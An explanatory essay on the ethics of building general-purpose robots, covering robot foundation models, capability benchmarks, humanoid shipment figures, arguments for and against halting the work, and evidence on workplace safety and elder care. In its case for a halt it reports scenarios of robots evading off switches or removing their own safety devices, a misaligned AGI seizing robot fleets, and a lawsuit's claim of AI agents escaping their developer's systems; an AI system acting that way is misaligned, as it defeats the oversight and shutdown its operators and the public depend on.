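# The Ethics of General-Purpose Robot Research: Openness, Secrecy and the Case for a Halt

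## What general-purpose robots are, and what "open", "secret" and "halt" mean

A general-purpose robot can learn many of the physical tasks humans do, including new ones. Almost all robots now at work do only the single job their makers built them for. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A robot vacuum is a little more adaptable, since it finds its way around a flat its makers never saw, but it only cleans floors. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). According to *Where Autonomy Works*, only a small fraction of industrial robots perceive their surroundings and act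 on them without a script or a human operator.

A robot's shape doesn't determine whether it is general-purpose. A humanoid, meaning a robot with a roughly human form, may do nothing but a rehearsed dance, while a pair of arms bolted to a table may run a model that learns new chores. News coverage tends to confuse humanoids with general-purpose robots, which makes general-purpose robots harder to count.

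People who ask whether anyone should build general-purpose robots have used two definitions of them. Under the looser one, the robot learns human-like physical tasks as it encounters them, so a robot placed on a building site would soon learn the jobs that need doing there. The stricter definition adds that the robot can build more robots like itself when a person tells it to. It would need enough dexterity for the work, but would not have to start the process or run a factory alone.

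That extra condition changes how fast a fleet can grow and whose cooperation that takes. A company that wants a million ordinary robots has to find people to assemble them, and those people can strike or quit. If robots do the assembly, each new robot speeds up production of the next. If a fleet could double every six months, a thousand robots would pass a million in five years. But the owner would still depend on suppliers of chips, motors, batteries and metal.

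No developer appears to have shown a robot that meets the stricter definition. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain put furniture assembly at the earliest of their five stages of development. The closest demonstration they found was a robot at Berkeley that positioned planks while a human drove the screws. They also found that no one had tried to have a robot wire the inside of a desktop computer. Robots already have some of the necessary skills. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed.

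### From camera images to movement

General-purpose robots are plausible because of the robot foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on varied data (images, text, robot movements) and controls a robot across many tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model in detail, from the American company Physical Intelligence.

Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen. The system receives pictures from several cameras and the current position of each joint. A planning model turns the instruction into a smaller next step, also in words, such as "open the fridge door". Those words leave out details such as where to grip the handle, so an image generator produces a picture of what each camera should see shortly afterwards if the step goes well. All of this goes into the main network, which has about five billion learned numbers, most of them in a part that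 began as a model for interpreting pictures and text. A smaller attached part, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of joint commands. The robot often carries out only the beginning of that sequence before the cameras supply new pictures and the cycle repeats.

Training teaches the network to imitate recordings by adjusting it so that it rates the movements that came next in each recording as likely. Formally, it maximises the average of log π(a | o, C), where a is the short run of future actions, o is the recent camera and joint readings, and C is the context, which includes the instruction.

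Many recordings show clumsy or failed attempts, and a network that imitates them all equally averages good technique with bad. Ai and colleagues therefore label recordings with their speed, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot is used, the operator prompts the model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The labels let the model learn from failures, and broadly the same approach lets it learn from videos of people doing chores.

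A humanoid also has to keep its balance, which requires faster reactions. *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, describes the company's first such model, in which a slow network interprets the scene and the goal while a fast one issues movement commands 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version, in which the fast network uses input from head cameras, palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors, along with the body's position, to control every joint from the legs to the fingers.

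A second route now uses general language models, the kind behind chatbots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models control of simulated and real robots. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of attempts at kitchen tasks when they directed a simulated arm's individual motions, and none got a simulated humanoid up off the floor. Speed was one obstacle, since legged balance needs roughly 83 commands a second and the models managed fewer than one. They did much better when they supervised a ready-trained movement model or wrote a program to control the robot. Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, also reported that its Claude Opus 4.7 worked about 20 times faster than the quickest human team on a set of robot-dog tasks, though its newest models still struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely.

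### What the best systems manage in late 2026

The hard test for a general-purpose robot is working in an unfamiliar home. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) explained that even a simple task becomes difficult when the objects and their places change from one house to the next. Rivière and Denain reached a similar view after reviewing the evidence task by task. Robots were already delivering food, and they picked goods in warehouses with over 99% reliability because warehouses can keep their surroundings stable. Elsewhere, most demonstrations showed a robot trained for one task in one setting, typically working three to ten times slower than a person.

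Figure ran the most informative household test since then in September 2026. It put robots running its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes around San Francisco that they had never entered, and had them tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Salvador reports that they finished 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical model without prior training on recordings of human behaviour. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, that partial success earned no credit, and that a single human safety intervention made the trial a failure. Speed was less impressive. In the company's video, folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to *Figure新模型来了* by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026).

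Figure ran this test on its own product. The test was also narrower than the looser definition requires, because the robots had already learned all three chores elsewhere and only the house and objects were new to them. Ai and colleagues come closer to having a robot learn a new task as it works. Their model could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance new to it, while a person talked it through the steps, and the researchers could then use the coaching to train the model's planning part to do the job unaided. The same model folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had no laundry training, about as well as expert human operators did by remote control on their first tries.

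Commercial use is more modest. During a ten-month pilot in 2025, a Figure robot at BMW's plant in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. The robot did a single repetitive job, and BMW put up extra safety barriers for it. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot that will arrive with basic autonomy. Owners can book a remote human expert for chores it can't handle. Salvador covers both cases and points out that any judgment of NEO's autonomy has to take the remote helper into account.

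The newest figures suggest that progress has sped up sharply. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, published on November 23, 2026 by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, places two general language models ahead of every model designed for robots. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is second. On five benchmarks, the best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Performance on precision tasks, which had not measurably improved in the year to August, also rose steeply.

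The leader still fully finishes only one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Those tasks come from a version of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that tests robots in simulation and on real hardware. Playground calculates that the leader would finish about nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, and about a quarter if progress falls back to its two-year trend. The higher projection extrapolates from only three months of progress. The gap between the two projections is probably the best indication of how uncertain forecasts for 2027 are.

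### How many humanoids there are

China is widely reported to have produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) traces the figure to a Chinese industry body, which counted shipments in those six months. In October Wei Wei, a senior official at China's industry ministry, also gave a number above 40,000 and said that production should pass 100,000 for the year. But *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026) reports Wei as saying that production had exceeded 40,000 "by the end of June", which could equally mean every humanoid China had made up to that date.

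Independent counts are about half as high. Counterpoint Research (2026) put worldwide shipments at just over 22,000 in the first half. GDN Online (2026) reports that another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100, more than 97% of them from Chinese makers. The ministry's number is easier to reconcile with these counts if it is a running total. Fortune (2026) gives a little over 13,000 shipments worldwide for 2025, and adding Counterpoint's 22,000 makes about 35,000 before counting any earlier years. The industry body's version is harder to reconcile with these counts.

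The safer figure is therefore around 20,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. For the whole year, Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 and Smart Analytics Global around 60,000, well below the ministry's 100,000. Part of that gap may be robots that factories have made but not sold. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that production has exceeded proven demand, and that makers must next show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

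It is also unclear what buyers do with them. Counterpoint finds that more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. But Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The two firms may be classifying the same robots differently, since a humanoid rented out to dance at a shopping centre could count as either entertainment or commercial use. Few of these machines are general-purpose in the sense that matters here. Figure, with its 56% in strangers' homes, shipped at most a few hundred robots in 2025.

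### Dual use, openness and halts

Work is dual-use when its makers intend it for good but others can also use it for harm. General-purpose robots are dual-use because they are general. A welding arm is fairly harmless to anyone outside its cage because its program contains one movement. A model that turns sentences into movements has no such limit unless its developers add one, and carrying a heavy load up a staircase takes the same skill whoever gives the order. Misuse by an owner is different from hijacking, which means taking control of a robot against the will of its owner or operator.

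Arguments about whether such work should be "open" or "secret" often go wrong because a developer can disclose one kind of information and withhold another. The first kind is that a project exists and what its robots can do. The second is its methods, code, data, designs and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The third is its safety evidence, meaning test results, failures and accidents.

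Physical Intelligence is open in some of these ways but not others. It announces its models and publishes papers on how they work, and anyone can download its older π0 and π0.5. But it offers its latest models to customers through a hosted service, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload data, and the company's computers adapt and run the model. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it without permission, whereas a company can switch off a hosted service. Berman and colleagues published detailed results on where language models fail at controlling robots, which readers can learn from without having any weights.

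Here, open research means work whose methods, code, data, designs or weights anyone can read and reuse. Secret development means hiding a project's existence, its abilities or its safety evidence. A company that keeps its code private but tells the public what its robots can do, and how they fail, is not developing in secret. Staged release and gated access fall between full release and no release. In staged release, a developer publishes in steps and watches for misuse between them. In gated access, users must identify themselves and accept terms.

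A "halt" can be a refusal, a pause or a moratorium. An engineer who refuses to work on general-purpose robots stops only their own contribution. A company that pauses stops one programme for as long as it chooses. A moratorium binds every developer, so it needs a law or an agreement and a way to catch violators. All three differ from a restriction, which limits particular capabilities, uses or places, such as a ban on mounting weapons, and lets other work continue.

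Anyone drafting a moratorium would also have to define what it covers, which has become harder in the past few months. When only robotics companies made robot foundation models, "robot research" described a fairly definite group of people. Now the top two systems in Playground's ranking are general language models from companies that sell chatbots and coding tools. Playground believes that these companies have begun training the models specifically for robot control, but concedes that the public results can't establish this. If the models instead learn to control robots as a by-product of general training, a ban on robot research could leave the main source of that ability untouched.

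## The case for halting the work

Few people have publicly argued that nobody should build general-purpose robots. Most of those who have done so came to the subject from concerns about AI, and their fullest argument is political. They assume the robots will work well and obey their owners, and they worry about the position of everyone who doesn't own a fleet of them.

### What people lose when nobody needs them

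A ruler can't police a country alone, or feed it. Someone has to carry the rifle and someone has to drive the grain lorry, and either of them can refuse. The argument for a halt is about what happens once that refusal stops mattering:

1. General-purpose robots can coerce people directly. A machine that can carry a wardrobe upstairs can also break down a door and drag out whoever is behind it.
2. They can replace soldiers and police, so a ruler no longer needs thousands of people who are willing to carry out orders.
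3. They can replace workers, so neither rulers nor owners need the population's labour, and a strike costs them little.
4. Ordinary people have political power largely because the powerful need them in those two roles.
5. So once such robots are cheap and numerous, whoever controls them can rule without anyone else's consent, and everyone else will struggle to undo it.
6. Nobody should build something with that result without a dependable way to prevent it, and nobody has one.
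7. Therefore nobody should build general-purpose robots, or at least not yet.

The first premise adds little by itself, since governments already have plenty of ways to hurt people. The second and third matter more. A better rifle makes a soldier deadlier, but the army still needs the soldier, whereas a robot can replace him. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a lab called Convergent Robotics to study the safety of AI that acts physically, write that enough automation reduces the number of people who must agree to a coup from thousands to a few at the top. Replacing soldiers also removes possible witnesses. A human guard may leak a document or let a prisoner escape, but a robot guard will do neither unless someone designed it to.

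The third premise does not depend on a coup. If robots do most of the work, a government funded by taxes on robot owners has less reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated or content, and citizens' position could worsen over decades without any single event for them to resist. Alt and colleagues expect robots to concentrate wealth even more than other AI does, because running a fleet takes factories, supply chains and repair depots as well as computing power. In the outcome they fear, a few fleet owners keep most of what the robots produce, while people do insecure jobs that robots can't yet do.

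The case for a halt applies to robots in particular because other AI, as Alt and colleagues put it, acts on the physical world only through human hands. Office software threatens jobs too, but as long as this is true, people who lose their desk jobs can still offer physical labor that the owners of AI need. General-purpose robots would remove the need for that labor as well.

The fourth premise is the most open to criticism. Besides their military and economic usefulness, citizens have votes, courts and officials who are used to obeying the law. Critics can also examine the historical evidence on how closely political rights have followed that usefulness. A defender of the argument would answer that a court order has effect only if people enforce it.

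The word "yet" in the conclusion matters because of the fifth premise. Alt and colleagues point out that once machines do most of the physical work in a place, people rebuild it to suit them, as they already have in warehouses and ports. Workers also lose the practical knowledge they would need to take the job back or supervise it properly. Alt and colleagues compare this with the trouble city planners now have undoing decades of building for cars. If they are right, stopping early is much easier than stopping late, but an early halt has to come before anyone can see the harm.

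### Whom to worry about

One common worry is that a small group of fanatics or criminals could get hold of robots that can build more robots, make millions of them, arm them and seize a country. This scenario requires the stricter definition of a general-purpose robot. An obvious weakness is that the group would still need suppliers, factory space and a great deal of money, and anyone who can get all that without attracting attention is already powerful.

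Some opponents of the robots accept this objection and conclude from it that the most likely culprits are today's rich and powerful, who would be glad to no longer need or fear the rest of the population. In their view, talk of rogue groups, or of China, distracts people from the owners in their own countries.

This disagreement changes which remedies make sense. Someone who fears fanatics can support vetting customers, licensing factories and keeping designs private. These measures leave the robots with governments and large companies, so they are useless or worse to someone who fears those institutions. The only options left are to spread the robots very widely or not to build them. Spreading them offers limited protection, because a household with one robot is no match for a company with a million. The political argument therefore supports a halt more naturally than it supports restrictions.

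Those who make the claim about elites offer no evidence that anyone is planning such a thing, so it is more a suspicion than a finding. But the argument doesn't depend on it. Robots last, and fleets and governments change hands, so the argument requires only that at some point, in some country, whoever controls a large fleet decides to use it. People who agree on everything else may still disagree about how likely that must be before it outweighs the good that robots could do.

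A frequent objection is that the same reasoning would rule out every dual-use technology. It would if the only complaint were that robots can do harm, since steel, lorries and radios can too. But rulers who used those technologies still needed steelworkers, drivers and operators. Mechanisation has been reducing the number of people needed for two centuries, so robots differ from earlier technologies in degree. Defenders of a halt reply that the degree matters, because rulers have to bargain with the people they need, even if they need only a tenth as many, and would no longer have to if they needed no one.

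Others object that drones and armed robot dogs are a nearer danger than a machine that folds towels, and for now they are probably right. Yet even purpose-built ground robots have not replaced infantry. Keaten (2026) reports in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that Ukraine, despite its shortage of soldiers, has used ground robots mainly to bring up supplies and evacuate people. Its attempts to field armed ones in large numbers have had limited results so far. Someone who favours a halt can accept all of this, because a weapon built for one purpose replaces only the people who did that job. A population's leverage comes from all its jobs together, including building and repairing the weapons.

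### Robots that stop obeying

An older argument for a halt starts from the opposite assumption, that the robots won't obey. The historian Michael Bess makes it in a book appendix, *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*. Bess imagines a robot with human-level intelligence and human-like motives that sets out to improve itself, much as people do when they study or exercise. It redesigns its body and software, becomes more intelligent, and repeats the process. Each round is faster than the last, and within weeks its makers no longer recognise it.

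Bess argues that an off switch or built-in morals would not prevent this, because a truly autonomous robot will find ways around whatever its makers installed. A robot that can't do so, on this view, is only a sophisticated automaton, which is safer but also much less useful. Bess concludes that people should put off creating autonomous robots until they are "completely certain" that the robots would do no harm.

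Nobody could meet that standard, so in practice the delay would be permanent. The dilemma also omits the cases in between, which include most real systems. The robots in Figure's trial in rented homes adapted to unfamiliar houses, and nothing in their design gave them aims of their own. A general-purpose robot needs broad skill, which is different from the independent will that Bess has in mind.

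A robot that always obeyed its owner would remove Bess's fear, but it is also the robot that a would-be dictator needs. Making robots more obedient reduces the danger Bess describes but may increase the one in the political argument, so passing a safety test couldn't satisfy both kinds of critic.

Alt and colleagues describe a more modest version of the control problem. A robot that can handle tools might be able to remove a safety device from its own hardware. Shutting down a fleet could mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes. A permanent connection for remote shutdown would avoid this but give attackers a way in.

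A later AI could also use robots to act in the physical world. Suppose someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) and its aims turn out to differ from its makers'. Without capable robots, it would have to get people to do its physical work by persuading, paying or tricking them, but if fifty million such robots existed, it might only have to take over their software. This gives people who fear AGI a reason to oppose robots even if robotics research does nothing to bring AGI closer. The reason is weaker if such an AI could quickly design robots and get a company to build them, because a halt would then delay it only by the time it takes to set up the factories.

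### Does robotics research bring AGI sooner?

Some people who would avoid a career in robotics worry less about the robots than about AGI. If methods invented for robots also speed up AGI, then work on a robot that clears the table contributes to something far more dangerous. This worry assumes that AGI is worth delaying. Aguirre (2024) argues in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that it is, because people would probably be unable to control AI that outperforms nearly everyone across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and could get nearly all the benefits they really want from weaker systems.

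The most concrete link between robot research and other AI is continual learning, the ability to learn new things after training without losing the old ones. A chatbot can be useful with little of this, but a household robot needs much more because every kitchen is different and owners keep buying new appliances. The robot also has to pursue a goal through a long job while people and objects move around it. A design that solved these problems might work just as well in an AI without a body.

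Aguirre listed "embodied intelligence" and "learning and memory" among the abilities in which the AI of early 2024 fell well short of people. But the forecasts beside that list weaken the case against robotics. For each ability, Aguirre estimated the chances that AI would reach a high human level by making existing systems larger, by adding existing techniques, or only with new techniques.

| Ability | Larger systems alone | Known techniques added | New techniques needed |
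|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied intelligence | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Learning and memory | 5% | 75% | 20% |

If these numbers are about right, most of the remaining work was to combine existing parts, which a large AI company could do without a breakthrough in robotics. A roboticist working on continual learning would speed up AGI mainly in the one case in five where the field needs a new idea. The figures are Aguirre's guesses, made almost three years ago for a different purpose. They still show that an ability can be essential to AGI even if more research on it would do little to bring AGI sooner.

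The second link is the embodiment hypothesis, which states that a system learns certain abilities more efficiently if it can act in the physical world and sense the results. According to Alt and colleagues, many cognitive scientists and roboticists hold some version of it. Their example is intuitive physics, the everyday grasp of how things fall, slide and spill. Supporters can also point to evolution, which produced general intelligence through animals that had to find their way around and get food. This shows that the route works but not that it is the quickest, since evolution had no internet text to train on.

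Even if the hypothesis is true, robots may not bring AGI closer. A model might learn from a robot body how a full glass behaves without getting better at writing software or planning a company's budget. The case for a halt also depends on the claim that skills learned on physical tasks improve performance on non-physical ones. Alt and colleagues raise this as a possibility, and think that training on large amounts of real-world data could cause a sudden jump in ability. They also note that researchers still dispute how much the body matters even to human thought.

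Robotics, however, lags behind general AI. Alt and colleagues themselves write that digital AI now automates knowledge work in every sector of the economy. General models got this far without bodies, while robots still often fail at household chores. More recently, gains in general AI seem to have carried over to robotics, with two general language models at the top of Playground's ranking of robot-control systems. If progress mainly runs in that direction, halting robot research would barely delay AGI, and anyone who wants a delay should object first to work on the general models.

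Alt and colleagues argue that progress in language models doesn't automatically carry over to robotics, because these models are good at high-level plans but poor at spatial reasoning and intuitive physics. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did well in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but they credit its training mixture as well as the web-trained model inside it. Data from a variety of robots, images from the web and hand-written labels for subtasks made up 97.6% of the examples. They expect advanced physical intelligence to need different designs and training from those of language models. They also argue that a superintelligent language model wouldn't "solve" robotics, because robotics is a large collection of skills that AI has to acquire in real settings.

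Some of this is out of date because general models now lead the ranking, though even the top model fails at most of the hardest tasks. The argument also supports a halt less than it first appears to. A ban on robot research would slow robots more if their design has to differ more from a language model's, but discoveries in robotics would then contribute less to AGI.

An experiment could settle much of this. Developers would train two models of the same size with the same amount of computing, give one robot data and the other an equal amount of text or ordinary video, and then test both on work with no physical content, such as mathematics or law. If the model with robot data did better, and its lead grew with more robot data, opponents of robotics would have strong evidence. If the two performed equally well, the embodiment argument for a halt would mostly fail, even if the robot-trained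 model knew more about the physical world. The large AI companies may soon be able to run this experiment, if Playground is right that they have begun training their models for robot control.

For continual learning, the relevant evidence would be a method that roboticists invented and developers of general models later adopted. Alt and colleagues also say they would change their minds if a model acquired strong physical skills and a grasp of the physical world from text alone. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested were some way from that. But the models' failures concern whether text is enough for physical skill. They leave open whether physical skill helps with anything else, which the argument about AGI depends on. Until someone shows that it does, hastening AGI is a much weaker reason to halt robotics than the political one.

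### Who is calling for a halt

No organisation appears to have called for a halt to general-purpose robots. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 are about AI models, and robots do not appear in their main demands.

The most drastic demand is in a lawsuit that four American advocacy groups filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's systems in July and hacked another company's platform. It then covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the companies' own warnings of catastrophe. This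 opening argument does not mention robots.

Six weeks earlier, on September 29, more than 60 organisations and experts had called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on the development, financing and sale of "frontier AI". Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) gives the text. The signers define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could do severe or widespread harm to people. They don't mention robots in the definition or in their demands to governments, companies and investors, but a model that ran a large fleet of capable robots could fit the definition. Their conditions for lifting the moratorium include independent certification, working shutdown mechanisms and a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control. These three conditions address robots that disobey, so a fleet that obeyed a would-be dictator could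 meet them all.

The best-known statement, and the narrowest in scope, is the Future of Life Institute's. In October 2025 the campaign group called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. More than 800 prominent people signed at first, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the AI Safety Newsletter later put the number of signatures above 50,000. One signer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it wasn't a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. A prohibition on superintelligence doesn't address the political argument for a halt, because a robot with the abilities of a competent private and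 factory worker would be enough to make soldiers and workers dispensable, and neither ability requires superintelligence.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes closer. Its supporters include trade union bodies, the campaign group Pause AI and three of the four groups behind the lawsuit: Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The text, which Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces, opens by warning against replacing people in most jobs while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions "and their machines". That is close to the third and fifth premises above. Its articles on human control repeat the demand about superintelligence and add that nobody should design AI systems that can self-replicate. They don't mention robots. The rule on self-replication could cover a robot that builds more robots on request, or it could cover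 only systems that copy themselves without being told to.

Other appeals ask for less than a halt. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to help "buy time" for safety work. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, counts 1,386 signatures. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Alt and colleagues share many of the fears about robots, but they want research into making robots safe and plan to work directly with the companies that build them.

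If the plaintiffs won everything they ask for, the order would freeze new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems lead Playground's ranking. Physical Intelligence and Figure could continue their work, as could the Chinese companies that make nearly all the world's humanoid robots.

Governments and international bodies that have addressed robots specifically have asked for limits. In August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross called for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, though Keaten notes that they did not call for a blanket ban. China has drafted an ethics standard for humanoids that would require tamper-proof identification and a one-click switch to turn off a robot's emotional behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). These rules would govern how companies build humanoids, on the assumption that they will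 build them.

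## The case for continuing the work

A halt would also have drawbacks. Workers die every week in jobs that a capable robot could do, and care homes can't find enough staff to look after old people. Supporters of the work point first to these people, and argue that an engineer who builds robots to help them does nothing wrong, even if somebody later uses the machines for something else. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also says that the benefits of advanced robots will probably outweigh the risks in many settings.

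### Deaths and injuries at work

Injuries at work killed 5,070 people in the United States in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026). Of these, 1,032 were construction and extraction workers, 370 of whom died from falls, slips and trips. Some smaller trades have much higher death rates. Logging had 110.4 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.3 nationally, according to FOX6's *Deadliest jobs in America revealed*.

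Robots could prevent only some of these deaths. Transport incidents killed 1,937 people, and self-driving vehicles would do more than robots with hands to prevent most of those deaths. Another 733 people died by violence, including suicide, and 410 from overdoses. That leaves just under 2,000 deaths from causes such as falls, machinery, falling objects, fire and electric shock. If robots eventually took over enough dangerous work to prevent half of these (a guess, only to show the scale), each year of delay would mean about 1,000 more American deaths.

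The worldwide numbers are much larger. In *Quiet hazards at work are becoming harder to ignore*, Nafradi cites an International Labour Organization estimate of 2.93 million work-related deaths in 2019. Accidents caused about 330,000 of them and disease about 2.6 million. Robots could prevent some of the disease by keeping people away from fumes, dust and radiation. But Nafradi also writes that more than 840,000 deaths a year may be linked to strains such as working over 55 hours a week, and robots help with long hours only if employers let people go home earlier.

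The ILO's *Revolutionizing health and safety* (2025) describes work that robots can take over, such as furnace tapping, in which a worker stirs metal at 2,000 degrees Celsius with a long lance to remove the waste. Robots also dispose of bombs, deal with chemical spills and enter disaster sites too hot or radioactive for people.

Researchers disagree widely about how much robots have already improved workplace safety. The largest estimate comes from China, where the number of industrial robots rose from about 127,000 in 2013 to 757,000 in 2019. *Robots as Guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares cities by how many of their people had worked in industries that later took up robots heavily, such as car making. It attributes to robots about two-thirds of the fall in serious workplace accidents over those years and more than 70% of the fall in deaths. Chinese officials have reasons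 to under-report accidents, so the researchers also checked a household health survey and web searches about injury compensation, and both were consistent with this finding. Almost all of the improvement came from existing jobs becoming safer rather than from people losing them. The estimate could still include the effects of other changes that reached the same industries at the same time, such as newer factories.

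European results are much smaller. Reljic, Guarascio and De Simone studied European industries from 2011 to 2019 and found that rising robot use was associated with a 4.3% drop in the fatal injury rate and a 3.2% drop in the injury rate. Their summary, *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, appears on the website of the International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body, but it reports gains only in high-tech sectors such as electronics and pharmaceuticals. The researchers found none in low-tech manufacturing, where most of the injuries happen. The effect also disappeared in countries where firms must consult their workers' councils but don't need their agreement.

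Evidence from two other settings suggests why employers' choices matter so much. In a study of Amazon warehouses, robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more minor ones, such as sprains and strains. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that robots had taken over the heavy lifting and long walks, but some sites expected the remaining staff to pick goods two or three times as fast. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues found about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers in American areas with substantially more robots, but also more deaths from drugs and alcohol. In Germany they found less disability and no clear effect on mental health. Robots seem to make work safer where employers don't use all of the gain to raise the pace, but making robots more capable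 doesn't guarantee that employers will hold back.

### Care for old and disabled people

Japan has the best evidence on care because its need is most pressing. People aged 65 and over make up 29.3% of the population, and the government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Care work pays little more than the minimum wage and often injures workers' backs.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) studied 857 Japanese nursing homes using data from 2017, when 26% of them used robots. The most common kind monitored residents and alerted staff when someone fell or got out of bed. Others helped staff lift people, or helped residents walk, wash and use the toilet.

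Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a well-run home may both buy robots and find it easier to hire. The researchers therefore relied on differences in subsidies between prefectures. From 2015 Japan's prefectures could subsidise care robots, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. Some planned to subsidise many robots and others none, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with local staffing. The researchers used the number of subsidised robots each prefecture planned per nursing home to predict which homes would have robots, then estimated how staffing varied with that prediction rather than with whether homes actually had them.

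By this method, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28%, the number of nurses by 39% and total staff by about 26%. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. This is nearly the opposite of what people usually fear from automation. But all of the growth was in part-time and other flexible jobs, and the survey didn't record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have grown. The simple comparison had also shown a difference of only 3 to 8%, so the large figures depend heavily on the assumption that the subsidies affected staffing only through robots. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center, states that the method let the researchers isolate cause and effect with confidence. The paper itself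 is more cautious and recommends further tests.

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, three of the same researchers, also surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and 2022. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, they found that homes with more robots restrained residents less and had fewer cases of bed sores, and that carers moved towards tasks that need a human touch. Their summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, gives more modest staffing numbers. Doubling a home's monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7, was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses. These are correlations, so better homes may simply have bought more robots.

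According to that summary, homes that used more mobility robots, which help residents get about and look after themselves, had more falls. That should worry anyone who promises old people independence. Alt and colleagues expect physical AI to give elderly and disabled people more autonomy, but they offer no figures. Eggleston and colleagues review earlier research that includes robots that let patients eat with less help. In that research, nurses welcome machines for lifting but have stronger doubts about ones that bathe people, feed them or keep them company. A disabled person who would rather not depend on a stranger for washing may disagree with the nurses about bathing robots.

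### What only a general-purpose robot could add

The robots in all of these studies were earlier, specialised machines, such as bed sensors, hoists and the fixed welding arms that made Chinese factories safer. Someone who wants a halt can therefore accept every benefit so far, keep using these machines, and still oppose robots that can learn any job.

Supporters can reply that specialised machines have mostly been used for repetitive work in fixed surroundings. Many of the remaining deaths at work happen on roofs, in forests and on fishing boats. Helping someone at home is just as irregular, since a carer may have to cook, find a lost pair of glasses and get a frightened person out of the bath within the same hour. Nobody is likely to build a separate machine for each of these tasks. This is a good reason to expect large benefits from generality, but no study has yet measured the benefits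 that only general-purpose robots can bring.

Alt and colleagues suggest that physical AI could cut the cost of building houses, producing food and developing medicines as dramatically as generative AI cut the cost of software. If wages make up 40% of the cost of building a house and robots halve the wage bill, the building costs a fifth less, and the buyer, who also pays for the land, saves a smaller share. For costs to fall as they did in software, robots would also have to do most of the work in the quarries, sawmills and brickworks that supply the materials, and in the factories that make the robots. Food has a similar supply chain, from fertiliser to delivery.

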